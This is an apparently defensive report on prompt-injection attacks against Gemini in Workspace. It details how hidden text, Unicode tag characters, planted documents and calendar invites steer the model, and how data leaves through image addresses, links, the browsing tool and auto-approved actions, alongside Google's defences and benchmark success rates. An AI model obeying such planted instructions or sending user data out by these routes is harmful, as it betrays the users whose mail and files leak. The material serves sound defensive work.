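The security company HiddenLayer tried this on Gemini in Gmail in 2024. Its researchers emailed themselves instructions in white type and asked Gemini's side panel about the message. In one version, the instructions made Gemini recite a poem instead of describing the email. In another, they made it display a warning that the user's password had been compromised, with the address of a fake page for changing it. The researchers had replaced the full stops in that address with a similar-looking Arabic character to stop Gmail from turning it into a link, because a link might have revealed the hidden text.

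*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes the same trick working a year later, in a report that an outside researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI. The planted text was white and had a font size of zero. When the recipient opened the email and clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini's summary included a false security warning with a phone number.

Both tests show that Gemini could read and follow text that Gmail didn't display. Neither test stole any data, and the 0DIN attack wasn't zero-click because the recipient had to open the email. Neither report gives a success rate.

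Figueroa says that Gemini received the raw HTML. If so, the model had the information needed to detect that the text was invisible, but followed it anyway. He suggests adding a standing instruction to ignore visually hidden content, but this can work only if the model receives the formatting along with the words.

He also advises companies to strip or neutralize styles that make text white, transparent or size zero. Size-zero text is a fairly good warning sign, although marketing emails sometimes use hidden text to control the preview line in the inbox. White text is harder to judge because many legitimate emails have white words on a colored button, and an attacker can use a very pale grey instead. A useful filter therefore has to compare the text color with the background color.

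Switching to dark mode is a quick check that can reveal white text, as Pangea's *Phishing for Gemini* mentions. But some programs adjust text colors in dark mode, and size-zero text stays invisible, so hidden instructions may still be present even if this check finds none.

### Speaker notes, off-slide text and collapsed lists

Some text is out of sight without any special formatting. HiddenLayer put instructions in a presentation's speaker notes, which the audience doesn't see, and Gemini wrote a poem based on a 1980s song instead of summarizing the slides. Gemini in Slides did this as soon as the researchers opened the side panel, before they had asked anything.

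HiddenLayer says that tiny invisible text on the slide also works. A check should include text boxes dragged past the edge of a slide, which HiddenLayer doesn't mention, because they stay in the file but don't appear in a slideshow.

The researchers then noticed that instructions from their Slides test sometimes affected Gemini in Drive. They put two documents in one account, a rant about bananas and a file of planted instructions. When they asked for a summary of the banana document, Gemini followed the instructions in the other file. They also shared a planted document from one account with another, and the attack worked after they gave the document a name that mentioned bananas. This fits the earlier point that a planted item has to match the question.

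HiddenLayer's test is better evidence than Google's documentation that Gemini in Workspace can retrieve a file shared from another person's account. However, the test is two years old, and HiddenLayer doesn't say whether both accounts belonged to the same organisation.

Nassi and colleagues put their instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, where a user might notice them. But according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, the interface showed only the five most recent events, so an attacker could send six invitations to hide the planted one under "Show more". Gemini would still read it there.

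### How Unicode tag characters work

The methods above hide ordinary letters. Another method replaces them with characters that have no visible form at all.

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number, called a code point, to every character that computers exchange. Code points are usually written in hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. A capital H is U+0048 and a small i is U+0069. The chart in the Unicode Consortium's *Tags* (2024) covers the range from U+E0000 to U+E007F, which contains a second copy of the printable ASCII characters (the basic English letters, digits and punctuation). To find a character's copy, add E0000:

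$$\text{tag code point} = \text{ASCII code point} + \text{E0000}_{16}$$

For the word "Hi", this gives:

| Letter | Ordinary code point | Tag code point | Tag character as stored in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | U+0048 | U+E0048 | F3 A0 81 88 |
| i | U+0069 | U+E0069 | F3 A0 81 A9 |

UTF-8 is the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes. The tag characters were meant to label the language of a text, but the Unicode Consortium now discourages that use. They are now used legitimately only in a few flag emojis.

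These characters are invisible on screen because Unicode classes them as "default ignorable", meaning display software should draw nothing, not even a gap, if it doesn't support them. But they are still part of the text, as trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* explains, and they reach the language model with everything else.

For example, if a calendar title consists of a visible "Hi" followed by a hidden "Hi", the screen shows two letters, but a program that counts code points finds four. The title takes ten bytes, one for each visible letter and four for each hidden one.

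Sources differ on whether models can read the hidden letters. Promptfoo's *ASCII Smuggling for LLMs* says that models can, because their training data contains such characters. *Ascii Smuggling*, a page in the documentation for the security testing tool garak, says that only some models decode them.

### FireTail's comparison of assistants

FireTail, a company that sells monitoring for AI systems, tested several assistants in 2025. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* describes a simple test in which the visible text asked for five random words and the hidden text told the model to print the word "FireTail". Gemini printed "FireTail". This is a good test because the answer is harmless and would be very hard to explain if the model hadn't read the hidden text.

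*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the FireTail researcher vict0ni, also reports a test with a calendar invitation. The victim's calendar showed the title "Meeting", but Gemini read it out as "Meeting. It is optional." Adding more hidden text changed the organizer, description and meeting link that Gemini reported. The attack worked even if the victim didn't accept the invitation.

According to vict0ni, Gemini processes the hidden text "just by receiving the calendar object". The demonstration doesn't show this, because Gemini was reading the event to the user. The safer assumption is that the user has to ask about the calendar, as in the other invitation attacks.

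The only effect vict0ni describes is false information in Gemini's answers, although Cyber Security News claims that the false meeting link gave the attacker "covert access to calendar data". An attacker could use a false link to deceive an employee, but stealing data would take further steps.

FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (January 2026) describes a test of a related method, which hides text behind an emoji using variation selectors. These invisible characters normally select a version of a symbol, such as color or black and white. Gemini detected the unusual characters but couldn't decode the hidden word "hello" by itself. After the researchers gave it a decoding rule, it followed hidden commands.

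| Assistant | Tag characters, 2025 | Variation selectors, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Vulnerable when given the decoding rule |
| Grok | Vulnerable | Vulnerable on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| ChatGPT | Appeared to remove the characters | Not vulnerable |
| Claude | Appeared to remove the characters | Not vulnerable |
| Copilot | Appeared to remove the characters | Not listed |
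| Meta | Not listed | Not vulnerable |

The emoji method is less useful to an attacker because the model must be able to read the decoding rule. In FireTail's test, the rule was in the visible part of the prompt, where a person could also notice it. The two tests used different characters, so DeepSeek's better result doesn't mean that someone fixed the model between them.

The January article doesn't repeat the calendar test of the original flaw. Google answered the 2025 report with "no action", so a company should assume that tag characters still reach Gemini until its own test shows otherwise.

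#### Tag characters in real email

Finding tag characters in an email doesn't prove that someone is attacking an AI assistant. Microsoft (2026) built a search for them to catch hidden instructions, and found a phishing campaign aimed at people. The messages Microsoft sampled contained no hidden instructions. Matches rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. The senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that a filter looking for the whole word would miss it.

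The campaign shows that senders can deliver these characters on a large scale. Over 99% of the messages triggered Microsoft's other defences, such as checks on the sender's reputation, but a single planted email from an account with a good reputation may not trigger them.

### Checking a suspicious item

An administrator who has found a suspicious file, email or invitation can check it in five steps:

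1. **Extract the raw text.** In Gmail, "Show original" displays a message's source. A Google Doc can go into a plain text file, and a presentation into a PowerPoint file, which keeps speaker notes and off-slide text. The text of an invitation is in the calendar file attached to its email.
2. **Compare it with the displayed text.** For a short item, reading the two side by side is enough. For many items, software can take a picture of each one, recognize the words in the picture and compare them with the raw text.
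3. **List the invisible code points.** A short script can print the number, name and position of each one. Decoding any run of tag characters means subtracting E0000 from each.
4. **Remove or replace them in a copy.** The original should stay unchanged as evidence.
5. **Look at the result.** The administrator should run the list again and read the cleaned text, because a planted instruction may also be in ordinary letters.

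She should not ask an assistant to do this for her. The assistant may follow an instruction planted in the item, or miss the difference between the two versions. In December 2025, the security company LayerX tested a web page whose underlying text looked like fan fiction about a video game, while the browser displayed instructions that would let an attacker control the visitor's computer. All 11 non-agent assistants it tested, including Gemini, said the page was safe. The dangerous text was in the displayed version, so the comparison in step 2 has to check each version for text that is missing from the other.

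#### Mistakes that leave hidden text behind

An administrator has to decode an email's source before searching it for hidden characters, because email software often encodes messages for transport. A hidden H may appear in the source as "=F3=A0=81=88" or as part of a block of meaningless letters. According to trackr.live's *Unicode Tag Smuggling Is Prompt Injection With a Byte Signature*, some logs write each tag character as a pair of codes beginning with "\uDB40", and others lose the characters altogether.

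Standard normalization isn't enough, because its procedures, NFC and NFKC, convert equivalent forms of a character into one but leave tag characters in place, as trackr.live points out. Microsoft's advice to "normalize before you match" instead means explicitly removing or replacing invisible characters.

A script that lists only Unicode tag characters can miss hidden text. Tag characters are easy to list because Unicode puts them in its Format category, but variation selectors belong to a different category. Under FireTail's decoding rule, for example, a hidden H is U+E0138, a variation selector outside the tag range. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* describes a method that can encode any text with only two invisible characters. A script that lists every character Unicode classes as default ignorable covers far more of these possibilities.

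Cleaning text once may not be enough, because in some programming languages removing a hidden character can create another. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives an example in Java, which stores each tag character as two halves. An attacker can put a complete tag character between the two halves of another. When the filter deletes the one in the middle, the outer halves join to form a new tag character. AWS recommends repeating the cleaning until nothing changes and removing any unmatched halves.

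A company that builds its own assistant can clean text this way before it reaches the model. It can't do that between Drive and Gemini, because Google runs both. It could still filter incoming email before delivery, but files and invitations that arrive by other routes would need a separate check.

### False alarms

Microsoft's first search flagged every tag character, so it kept finding the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Each flag is a black flag emoji followed by five hidden letters, such as "gbwls" for Wales, and a character that marks the end. Removing the tag characters turns all three into plain black flags, which matters little in most offices.

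A filter can keep these flags by allowing those three exact sequences. It shouldn't exempt every message that contains a flag, because an attacker could add one to get a hidden instruction through. Length also helps distinguish flags from hidden instructions, since no flag has more than six tag characters in a row and a 60-character instruction needs 60. An attacker could scatter those characters among visible letters, so the filter should count the total in the item as well as the longest run.

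Other emojis depend on different invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium gives the sequence for a male detective as U+1F575 U+FE0F U+200D U+2642 U+FE0F. Three of these five code points are invisible. U+200D is the zero-width joiner, which combines neighbouring symbols into one. If a filter removes it, the detective and the male sign appear separately.

Some languages also use invisible characters. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, to keep certain letters within a word from connecting, so removing it causes spelling mistakes. Hebrew and Arabic text may contain invisible marks that control its direction, especially around English names and numbers. A company with customers in Israel or Iran would damage legitimate messages if it deleted all these characters.

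It therefore makes sense to remove tag characters outside the three flags automatically, but to review joiners, direction marks and variation selectors only when there are unusually many or they appear in odd places. For example, several hundred invisible characters after the word "Meeting" would warrant review, while a single joiner inside an emoji is normal.

### Instructions in plain sight

None of these checks would have stopped Miggo's calendar attack. *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (Gülen, 2026) reports that the planted text was in natural language that anyone who opened the event could read. The raw text and the displayed text would have matched, and a filter for invisible characters would have had nothing to remove. The checks would also miss an instruction in normal type on page 40 of a contract.

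## Checking the ways data can leave through images, links and actions

If Gemini follows a malicious instruction on page 40 of a contract, the stolen data still has to reach the attacker. It can leave through images, links or actions, and a control that blocks one of these routes often doesn't block the others.

### Images from outside servers

Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to create headings, links and images. The application converts the Markdown to HTML for the browser to display. As in GeminiJack, the browser then requests any outside image by its full address, including any data the model has added as parameters (text after a question mark).

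The user may see only a broken image icon, according to *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), a third party's notes on a conference talk by Nicolas Lidzborski of Google. An attacker can avoid showing the icon by sending back a transparent image one pixel wide. Johann Rehberger did this in an attack on Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, and describes it on his blog, Embrace The Red. He also spread the data over several image requests to get more out. The length of a single image address therefore doesn't limit how much an attacker can steal, but the length of the model's answer does.

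Sanitizing an answer means removing outside images from it. A Content Security Policy is a page's list of approved servers, which the browser enforces whatever the model writes. This makes the policy a strong control if the list is correct, but Google's list for Bard was incorrect.

### The Bard attack of 2023

In September 2023, Google gave Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, access to users' Drive, Docs and Gmail. Rehberger, working with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, soon found that Bard followed instructions in a Google Doc. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how they used this to steal data.

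The planted document was disguised as a notice from a legal department and contained instructions for Bard to print an image whose address ended with the first 20 words of the conversation. Unlike other chatbots, Bard needed several worked examples before it put the words in the right place, and Rehberger noted that it took him ten tries.

The first version failed because of the Content Security Policy. Bard wrote the image, but the browser blocked the request because the server wasn't on Google's list. The list allowed every address under google.com and googleusercontent.com. Those domains host Apps Script, a Google service where anyone can write a small program and give it a public address. Rehberger wrote a program that copied any data added to its address into his own Google Doc. He then pointed the image at that program, and the browser loaded it because the address belonged to Google.

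The list failed because it approved servers based on who owned them. To stop the theft, it would have had to exclude every server where a stranger can collect data sent to it, and Google's main domain hosts many services that strangers can use.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023. A month later, when he asked Google about a talk he was planning, the company told him it had fixed the flaw. The policy hadn't changed and Bard still displayed images, so he guessed that Google now stopped the model from inserting data into image addresses.

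The attack stole the opening of a chat, not files or emails, and the victim had to bring the document into the conversation. Rehberger pointed out that an attacker could share such a document with victims without their consent, but he didn't demonstrate it. GeminiJack later combined this kind of sharing with data theft.

The email assistant Superhuman AI repeated Google's mistake more than two years later. Willison reported in January 2026 that it allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and saves answers included in the web address of a request. A planted email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial and medical ones, to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the flaw as urgent and fixed it. Developers who need to allow images are safer permitting only a server that hosts nothing but the company's own pictures.

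### Google's claim about EchoLeak

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, published on 13 June 2025, describes, among other defences, a sanitizer that finds the addresses of outside images and doesn't display them. Google wrote that this made EchoLeak, the image theft found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, "not applicable to Gemini". In the same month or a few weeks earlier, Noma reported GeminiJack, which also sent data out through an image.

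Google's claim about EchoLeak is consistent with the flaw Noma found, because Google defines "Gemini" near the start of the article as Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app. Noma found its flaw in the product now called Gemini Enterprise. But other sites have quoted the claim without the definition, and an administrator who saw only that sentence could reasonably have thought it covered everything with Gemini in its name.

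The likeliest reason for the gap is that Google's products use different code to display answers, and that the sanitizer was part of only some of them. This is an inference, which none of the published accounts of GeminiJack confirms. The best evidence for it is that Google has repeatedly dealt with this problem one product at a time:

- Rehberger reported an image theft in the Generative AI Studio of Vertex AI on 30 August 2023, three weeks before his Bard report, as Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* recounts. Google fixed it there, but Bard still had the problem.
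- Google AI Studio had the flaw too. Google fixed it within a day of Rehberger raising it publicly with an employee, by showing image tags as text.
- In 2025 Tenable reported a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps engineers read system logs. The Google Cloud team responded by turning off clickable links in that tool's log summaries.

A second possibility is that Gemini Enterprise had a sanitizer that recognized images in Markdown but missed them in HTML. Levi complained that Google didn't filter HTML, and Rehberger succeeded in Google AI Studio by asking the model directly for an HTML image tag. 0DIN describes an attack on Antigravity, a Google programming tool, in which the same image was written in five formats at once. Sanitizers treat the formats differently, and the attacker needs only one to get through.

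Whether the two products shared display code matters to companies that use only Gemini in Workspace. If they shared a sanitizer that missed HTML, Gemini in Workspace may have had the same hole in June 2025. GeminiJack is not evidence of a flaw in the Workspace sanitizer if the display code was separate. The fixes that TechRepublic and others reported don't show which is true, because they concern retrieval.

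A company that uses Agent Search on its intranet has another reason to check, because its own developers may have written the page that displays the answers. If they did, removing outside images is probably their job.

### Clickable links

A link can carry data in its address just as an image can, but the browser doesn't send anything until somebody clicks. Stealing data through a link therefore takes one click, even if everything before it happened without the victim's involvement. That click may be easy to get, because the user sees a few words such as "full delivery schedule" in an answer from her company's assistant and has to hover over the link to see the address.

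#### Suspicious-link removal

Gemini checks the links in its answers against Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous sites, and replaces unsafe ones with the words "suspicious link removed". This works well against known phishing sites but badly against data theft, because an attacker can register a new domain that Safe Browsing has no record of.

Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* makes this objection. The security company reported the one-click theft to Google on 5 October 2025, and Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". Google also said the problem wasn't severe enough to track as a security bug. Checkmarx accepted the answer but argued that Google should then warn users about the risk.

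Google has a point about feasibility, at least for a filter that looks only at the address. Many legitimate links contain long strings of characters, including links to ordinary Google Docs and links for tracking a parcel or resetting a password. Such a filter can't easily tell these strings from an encoded email.

#### Warning pages

Some Google products show a page asking the user to confirm before she follows a link. Colab, Google's online programming notebook, does this by putting a google.com address in front of each link. But Embrace The Red found that links to Google's own domains opened without the warning, including links to Apps Script programs like the one that collected data from Bard. Tenable also saw Gemini redirect links through a google.com address, but doesn't report whether a warning appeared.

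Tenable's link attack used a malicious website to add searches to the victim's search history, which Gemini read to personalize its answers. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* explains that the planted searches made Gemini answer a greeting with a link containing the victim's saved information, such as her name and location. The data left only if she clicked the link. Google withdrew the model that had made this possible and continued to strengthen the feature.

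#### Removing addresses that no source contained

In his talk, Lidzborski described a more promising idea, which he calls link grounding. The software removes any address in an answer that doesn't appear in the material the model was given, whether or not the address looks dangerous. An address containing stolen text won't match any source, because the attacker didn't know the data and so couldn't have written the complete address in advance.

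Software that checks only a link's domain can let stolen data through. If a planted document contains a plain link to the attacker's home page, the software will also accept the same link with a stolen email added to the end. Glean, which sells a workplace search assistant, offers both domain and full-address matching, and describes full-address matching as stricter because it rejects links with added parameters.

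Strict matching can also block useful links, since an assistant sometimes builds a web address itself, for example to open a map at a supplier's street address. It is unclear from the notes on the talk which kind of matching Google uses or which Workspace features have it. If full-address matching now covers Gemini's answers, it should stop the link that Checkmarx reported, but Checkmarx's article predates the talk and includes no test of this.

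### Addresses that Gemini opens itself

By 2025, Gemini restricted images and links well enough that Tenable looked for a way to get data out without using the displayed answer. It found one in the browsing tool, which lets Gemini fetch a web page and summarize it. To fetch a page, the tool has to send an address to a server, and that address can contain data.

A plain instruction to visit a site and pass along the user's saved information failed because Gemini treated it as suspicious. The researchers then opened "Show thinking", which displays the model's intermediate steps, and saw how Gemini phrased its calls to the browsing tool. When they wrote their instruction in the same form, Gemini filled in the saved information and requested the page, and the researchers' server recorded the data.

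Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* adds that Gemini asked for no confirmation and that the protections for images and links didn't apply. Gemini's answer didn't have to contain anything unusual. The request presumably came from Google's servers, so a company would find no sign of the theft in its own network logs. The data was a test user's saved information and location. Tenable suggests that other Google services might have been at risk too, but doesn't report taking emails or files.

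Tenable reported the flaw on 16 April 2025. Google told Tenable on 18 June that it had fixed the flaw, and Tenable found the next day that its attack no longer worked. Data could therefore still leave by this route when Google published its statement about EchoLeak on 13 June, and for at least five days afterwards. That statement was about images and did not rule out data theft by other routes.

Tenable writes that Google "now prevents exfiltration from browsing in indirect prompt injections", but doesn't explain how. Tenable's retest is good evidence that the original attack stopped working, but one retest can't cover every other way of getting Gemini to open a page.

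#### Blocking the web after reading company data

A simple rule would cover most of those other ways. Once Gemini has read anything from Workspace, the software blocks contact with outside sites for the rest of the conversation. Lidzborski gave this as an example of a control enforced in code rather than by the model's judgment. The software tracks what has entered the context and removes abilities accordingly.

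The furniture buyer would notice the restriction if she asked Gemini to read a supplier's quotation and then look up competitors' prices online. She could ask it to look up the prices first instead. The web pages might contain planted instructions, but once Gemini read her company's files, it could no longer send anything to a website. It could still leak data through an image or an email, so images and emails need their own controls.

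*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) confirms that Workspace has rules about which tools Gemini may use in sequence. A central policy engine runs these rules, along with user confirmation and URL sanitization. Google can change the rules through configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. Gavish doesn't publish the rules, so it isn't clear whether any of them blocks Gemini from accessing the web after it reads Workspace data.

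#### Leaking data without adding any text

Restricting the tool to addresses that already appear in a source would have stopped Tenable's request, but it wouldn't completely stop a more patient attacker. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* discusses a way around this kind of defence, in which the attacker prepares thousands of addresses and tells the model what each one stands for. Gemini's choice of address would then reveal information, even if Gemini added nothing to the address itself.

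Suppose, for illustration, that a planted document lists 1,000 addresses for the first half of a six-digit login code and another 1,000 for the second half. Two requests then reveal the whole code:

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ possible codes}$$

A long email would need far more requests, so the defence still greatly reduces what an attacker can take. Rehberger suggests not letting an assistant open the same address twice in one session. If each letter had only one address, the word "finance" would then lose its second "n". An attacker could prepare several addresses for each letter, but that would make the document longer and stranger.

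### Events, emails and sharing

An assistant that can change things in Workspace can leak data without contacting an outside website. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes Miggo's attack, in which Gemini wrote private meeting details into a new event that the attacker could read.

Sending data by email would be more direct, since an attacker can receive it at any address and an email can hold far more text than a link. Changing a file's sharing settings might be even worse, because Gemini wouldn't need to copy the file into an answer. The limits on what a model can write wouldn't apply, and the attacker could also read later versions of the file. The GeminiJack and calendar demonstrations used neither method, but Gemini Enterprise's connectors support both.

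Some older controls help because Gemini acts with the employee's permissions. If an administrator has turned off external sharing in Drive, the employee can't share a payroll file with someone outside the company, and Gemini shouldn't be able to do it for her. Company rules that inspect outgoing email should also apply to messages Gemini sends, though an administrator would need to test this.

#### User confirmation

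For actions a company wants to allow, the main safeguard is to ask the user first. In Google's example, a user tells the Gemini app to delete all her events on a Saturday. Gemini finds three, shows them to her and asks her to confirm before deleting them. Google says "potentially risky operations" may trigger such a request, but it doesn't list them all. In the talk, Lidzborski recommends human confirmation for changes to data and to sharing.

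A confirmation request is most useful when the user didn't ask for the action. If she wanted a summary of Tuesday's meetings and sees a request to approve emailing it to an unfamiliar address, she has a good chance of noticing. If she did ask for an email, and the planted text changed only the recipient, she has to read the request closely to catch the change.

Confirmation is also more reliable when ordinary software requires it before every change to sharing, because a planted instruction can't override that requirement. If the model decides when to ask, or interprets the user's reply, an attacker can try to mislead it. In 2025, SafeBreach got Gemini to take a user's answer to a harmless question as permission for something else. A button that names the action and the recipient is therefore safer than a "yes" in conversation.

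#### Approval out of habit

People stop reading approval requests when nearly all of them are fine. Lidzborski acknowledged this in his talk, predicting that users will verify things at first and then "just become approval bots".

Suppose an employee sees 20 confirmation requests a day over 250 working days, or 5,000 a year, and one of them comes from a planted instruction. She has to catch that one after correctly approving thousands of others, and she probably spends only a second or two on each. Asking her more often would make this worse. It makes more sense to skip confirmation for actions she can easily undo and require it when data goes to a new person.

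Two attacks on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant for programmers, show the risk of settings that approve actions automatically. In the first, which the security company Tracebit reported in June 2025, the planted text began with a harmless search command that a programmer would probably mark "always allow". According to SC Media, the same line also contained a long blank space followed by commands that sent data to an outside server. Google released a fix on 25 July. In the second, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a theft through a connection to the automation service Zapier. The connection's default configuration approved every action, so the user never saw a request. Neither attack involved Workspace's own confirmations, but a company that connects other tools to an assistant should look for similar defaults.

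Lidzborski also proposed measuring the share of AI decisions that people reject. According to the notes on his talk, a falling share is a sign that the assistant is getting closer to what users want, but it could equally mean that users have stopped reading the decisions. An administrator could check by occasionally sending staff a harmless request that they ought to refuse, much as companies send fake phishing emails in training.

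A better approach is to block some actions without asking the user. In Lidzborski's scheme, the assistant first lists what it plans to do. Separate software compares the plan with the user's request, then allows the plan, blocks it or asks the user to decide. Summarizing meetings doesn't require sending an email, so the software could block the email without asking. *Surviving the Perfect Storm*, the resource page for the talk, recommends further reading on Conseca, a framework that writes security rules for each task, but this isn't evidence that Workspace uses it.

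### Exits and controls compared

| Exit | Control | Product the control is documented for | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside image | A sanitizer doesn't display it | Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app | An image format or permitted server that the developers overlooked |
| Outside image | Unknown, since Google hasn't published how it fixed GeminiJack | None for Gemini Enterprise | A variation on GeminiJack may still work |
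| Clickable link | Safe Browsing check and removal | Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app | A new domain passes, and the user clicks |
| Clickable link | Removal of addresses that no source contained | Workspace, according to notes on Lidzborski's talk | Weak matching; addresses that the planted item itself supplies |
| Clickable link in a log summary | The address appears as plain text | Gemini Cloud Assist | The user copies the address into her browser |
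| Page that Gemini opens | An unspecified block on theft through browsing | Gemini's browsing tool | Other ways of getting Gemini to open an address |
| Page that Gemini opens | No outside requests after Gemini reads Workspace data | Workspace, as an example in Lidzborski's talk | Google may not apply it everywhere |
| New event, email or sharing change | User confirmation | Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app, for actions Google doesn't fully list | Actions without a confirmation; approval out of habit |
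| Sharing a file outside the company | External sharing turned off | Drive | Colleagues' accounts; the other exits |

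## Judging whether Gemini will ignore planted instructions

A company can't block every way data could leave without giving up much of what it bought the assistant for, so it also depends on Gemini ignoring instructions that strangers plant. Google runs the defences meant to ensure this, and customers see little of them apart from an occasional warning. Anyone judging them has to rely on Google's descriptions and a few outside tests.

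### Four defences and where they act

After the search retrieves a planted document, a content classifier may catch it. This is a separate model that reads emails and files and estimates whether they contain malicious instructions. Google's June 2025 post describes three outcomes. If every item looks malicious, the user gets no answer. If only some do, the software leaves those out and Gemini answers from the rest. If none do, Gemini answers from all of them.

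Google writes in the same post that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but it gives no detection rate for planted instructions.

The second defence, which Google calls security thought reinforcement, surrounds the retrieved content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any instructions in the content. Reminders are easy to add and don't depend on recognizing an attack. But they share the context with the attacker's text, and the model may still follow the attacker. In a March 2026 talk, Lidzborski described a related technique: developers enclose outside content in special markers and train the model to ignore commands between them. According to *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google*, he called this layer "absolutely not perfect" and thought it made attacks a little harder.

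Training on attacks, or model hardening, changes the model itself. Google trains Gemini on many examples of content with planted instructions so that it carries on with the user's request. This protection should apply in any product that uses the model, even one without a classifier, which helps a company with as many assistants as Google. However, two products called Gemini may run on different versions of the model.

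The fourth defence acts after the model has chosen an action. Ordinary software sits between the model and its tools and applies fixed rules about which tools may run, and in what order. One example is the rule that blocks web access after Gemini reads company data. Lidzborski's version also uses rules based on where text came from. Once a search brings in a stranger's document, the software disables some tools or requires the user's approval, whether or not Gemini has detected anything wrong. This defence can fail if nobody has written a rule for the situation, or if the software misidentifies the document's origin.

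### How Google updates and tests the defences

In Google's April 2026 post, Gavish describes the cycle Google uses to update its defences against new attacks. Google learns of these attacks from its own red teams (people and programs that attack a system to find its flaws), paid outside researchers, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue. A tool called Simula then generates variants, which Google uses to retrain the classifiers, revise the instructions for its model-based defences, and harden Gemini.

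For urgent cases, Google can use its policy engine for a "regex takedown", which blocks text that matches a particular pattern. This is quick and predictable, but an attacker can get past it by rewording the text, so a rule in code is not automatically a strong defence. A rule against opening web pages after reading company mail is stronger because it applies whatever the attacker writes.

To measure a defence, Google simulates attacks on Workspace applications such as Gmail and Docs, once with the defence on and once with it off. This design is sound because it tests the whole product and isolates what one layer contributes. If, hypothetically, 20 of 100 attacks succeed with the classifier off and 5 succeed with it on, the classifier stops 15 attacks that the other layers would have missed.

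The comparison has to include those other layers, because defences can overlap. If a classifier and a hardened model each stop 80 of 100 attacks, and their failures are unrelated, about 4 attacks get past both. If both miss the same 20, the second defence stops no additional attacks. Two defences trained on the same catalogue of attacks could easily miss the same ones.

Gavish publishes no attack success rates, with or without the defences. He writes that hardening has reduced the rate without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but a reader can't tell whether it fell from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. The only percentage in the post, a 75% boost in generating synthetic data, measures the supply of test material.

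Google also tests its classifiers on data it didn't use to train them, which shows whether they have learned more than the exact examples they saw. But if the training and test data both came from the same catalogue of known attacks, a good result is still weak evidence of how well a classifier will handle an attack that nobody has catalogued.

### Adaptive attacks and the model cards

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks tends to overstate how well it works, because developers build the defence with those attacks in mind. A real attacker changes an attack that fails and tries again, which security researchers call an adaptive attack.

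Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI research laboratory, described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini, because finding such weaknesses by hand is slow. The laboratory ran adaptive attacks against past, current and in-development versions of the model. Google then credited training on adversarial data with a significant improvement in Gemini 2.5. That was several versions ago, so any rate measured on Gemini 2.5 is out of date. Testing with adaptive attacks still matters because SafeBreach got past Google's earlier fixes in the same way, by revising an attack that had stopped working.

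Model cards, the documents developers publish with each new model, would be the natural place to look for current figures. VentureBeat reports that in the card for Gemini 3, Google called it "our most secure model yet" and claimed increased resistance to prompt injection. Google reported improvements over earlier models but no absolute success rates for attacks. Anthropic has published such rates for four kinds of agent use.

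Google DeepMind's later model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, reports safety scores from automated tests as percentage-point changes from an earlier model. A five-point improvement could mean that a rate fell from 6% to 1% or from 60% to 55%, and a customer would view those results very differently. The limitations section of *Gemini 3.6 Flash* mentions continuing work on jailbreak resistance, but a planted instruction to search a mailbox may not need a jailbreak.

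### What APEX-Harm found about three Gemini models

The newest absolute rates come from *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026), a university study that had some support from Google.org and Google Cloud. It tested 12 models on office tasks in banking, law and consulting. Each model worked as an agent in a simulated company with 115 to 328 files per task, plus email, calendar and chat. The researchers built 180 attacks from 15 tasks, in six categories of 30. They recorded whether the agent read the planted text (exposure), whether the attack succeeded, and how well the agent did its assigned job.

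Static prompt injection is the category closest to a planted Workspace document, in which the attacker knows three or four keywords from the task and puts instructions into a file, email, chat message or calendar event.

| Model | Exposure to static planted text | Success of static planted text | Success across all six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93% | 50% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 37% | 46% |
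| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 0% | 33% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash read the planted text in all 30 cases and never followed the instructions in it, a large improvement on a model only two versions older. Gemini 3.8 Flash also had the highest mean task score of the 12 models, at 0.877 out of 1, so the improvement didn't come from doing less work.

Most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 33% overall attack success rate comes from attacks that involve running programs. When the user asked the agent to run a script that the attacker had secretly replaced or supplied, the attack succeeded in 67% to 87% of cases. These results matter to a company whose assistant runs code, but they are of little use for estimating the risk to a buyer who asks Gemini about delivery dates. It would therefore be wrong to quote 33% as the chance that the model obeys a planted document.

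Quoting 0% would also be wrong, because 30 cases are too few to establish it. If the true rate over cases like these were 9.5%, a run of 30 failures would still happen about one time in twenty:

$$(1 - 0.095)^{30} \approx 0.05$$
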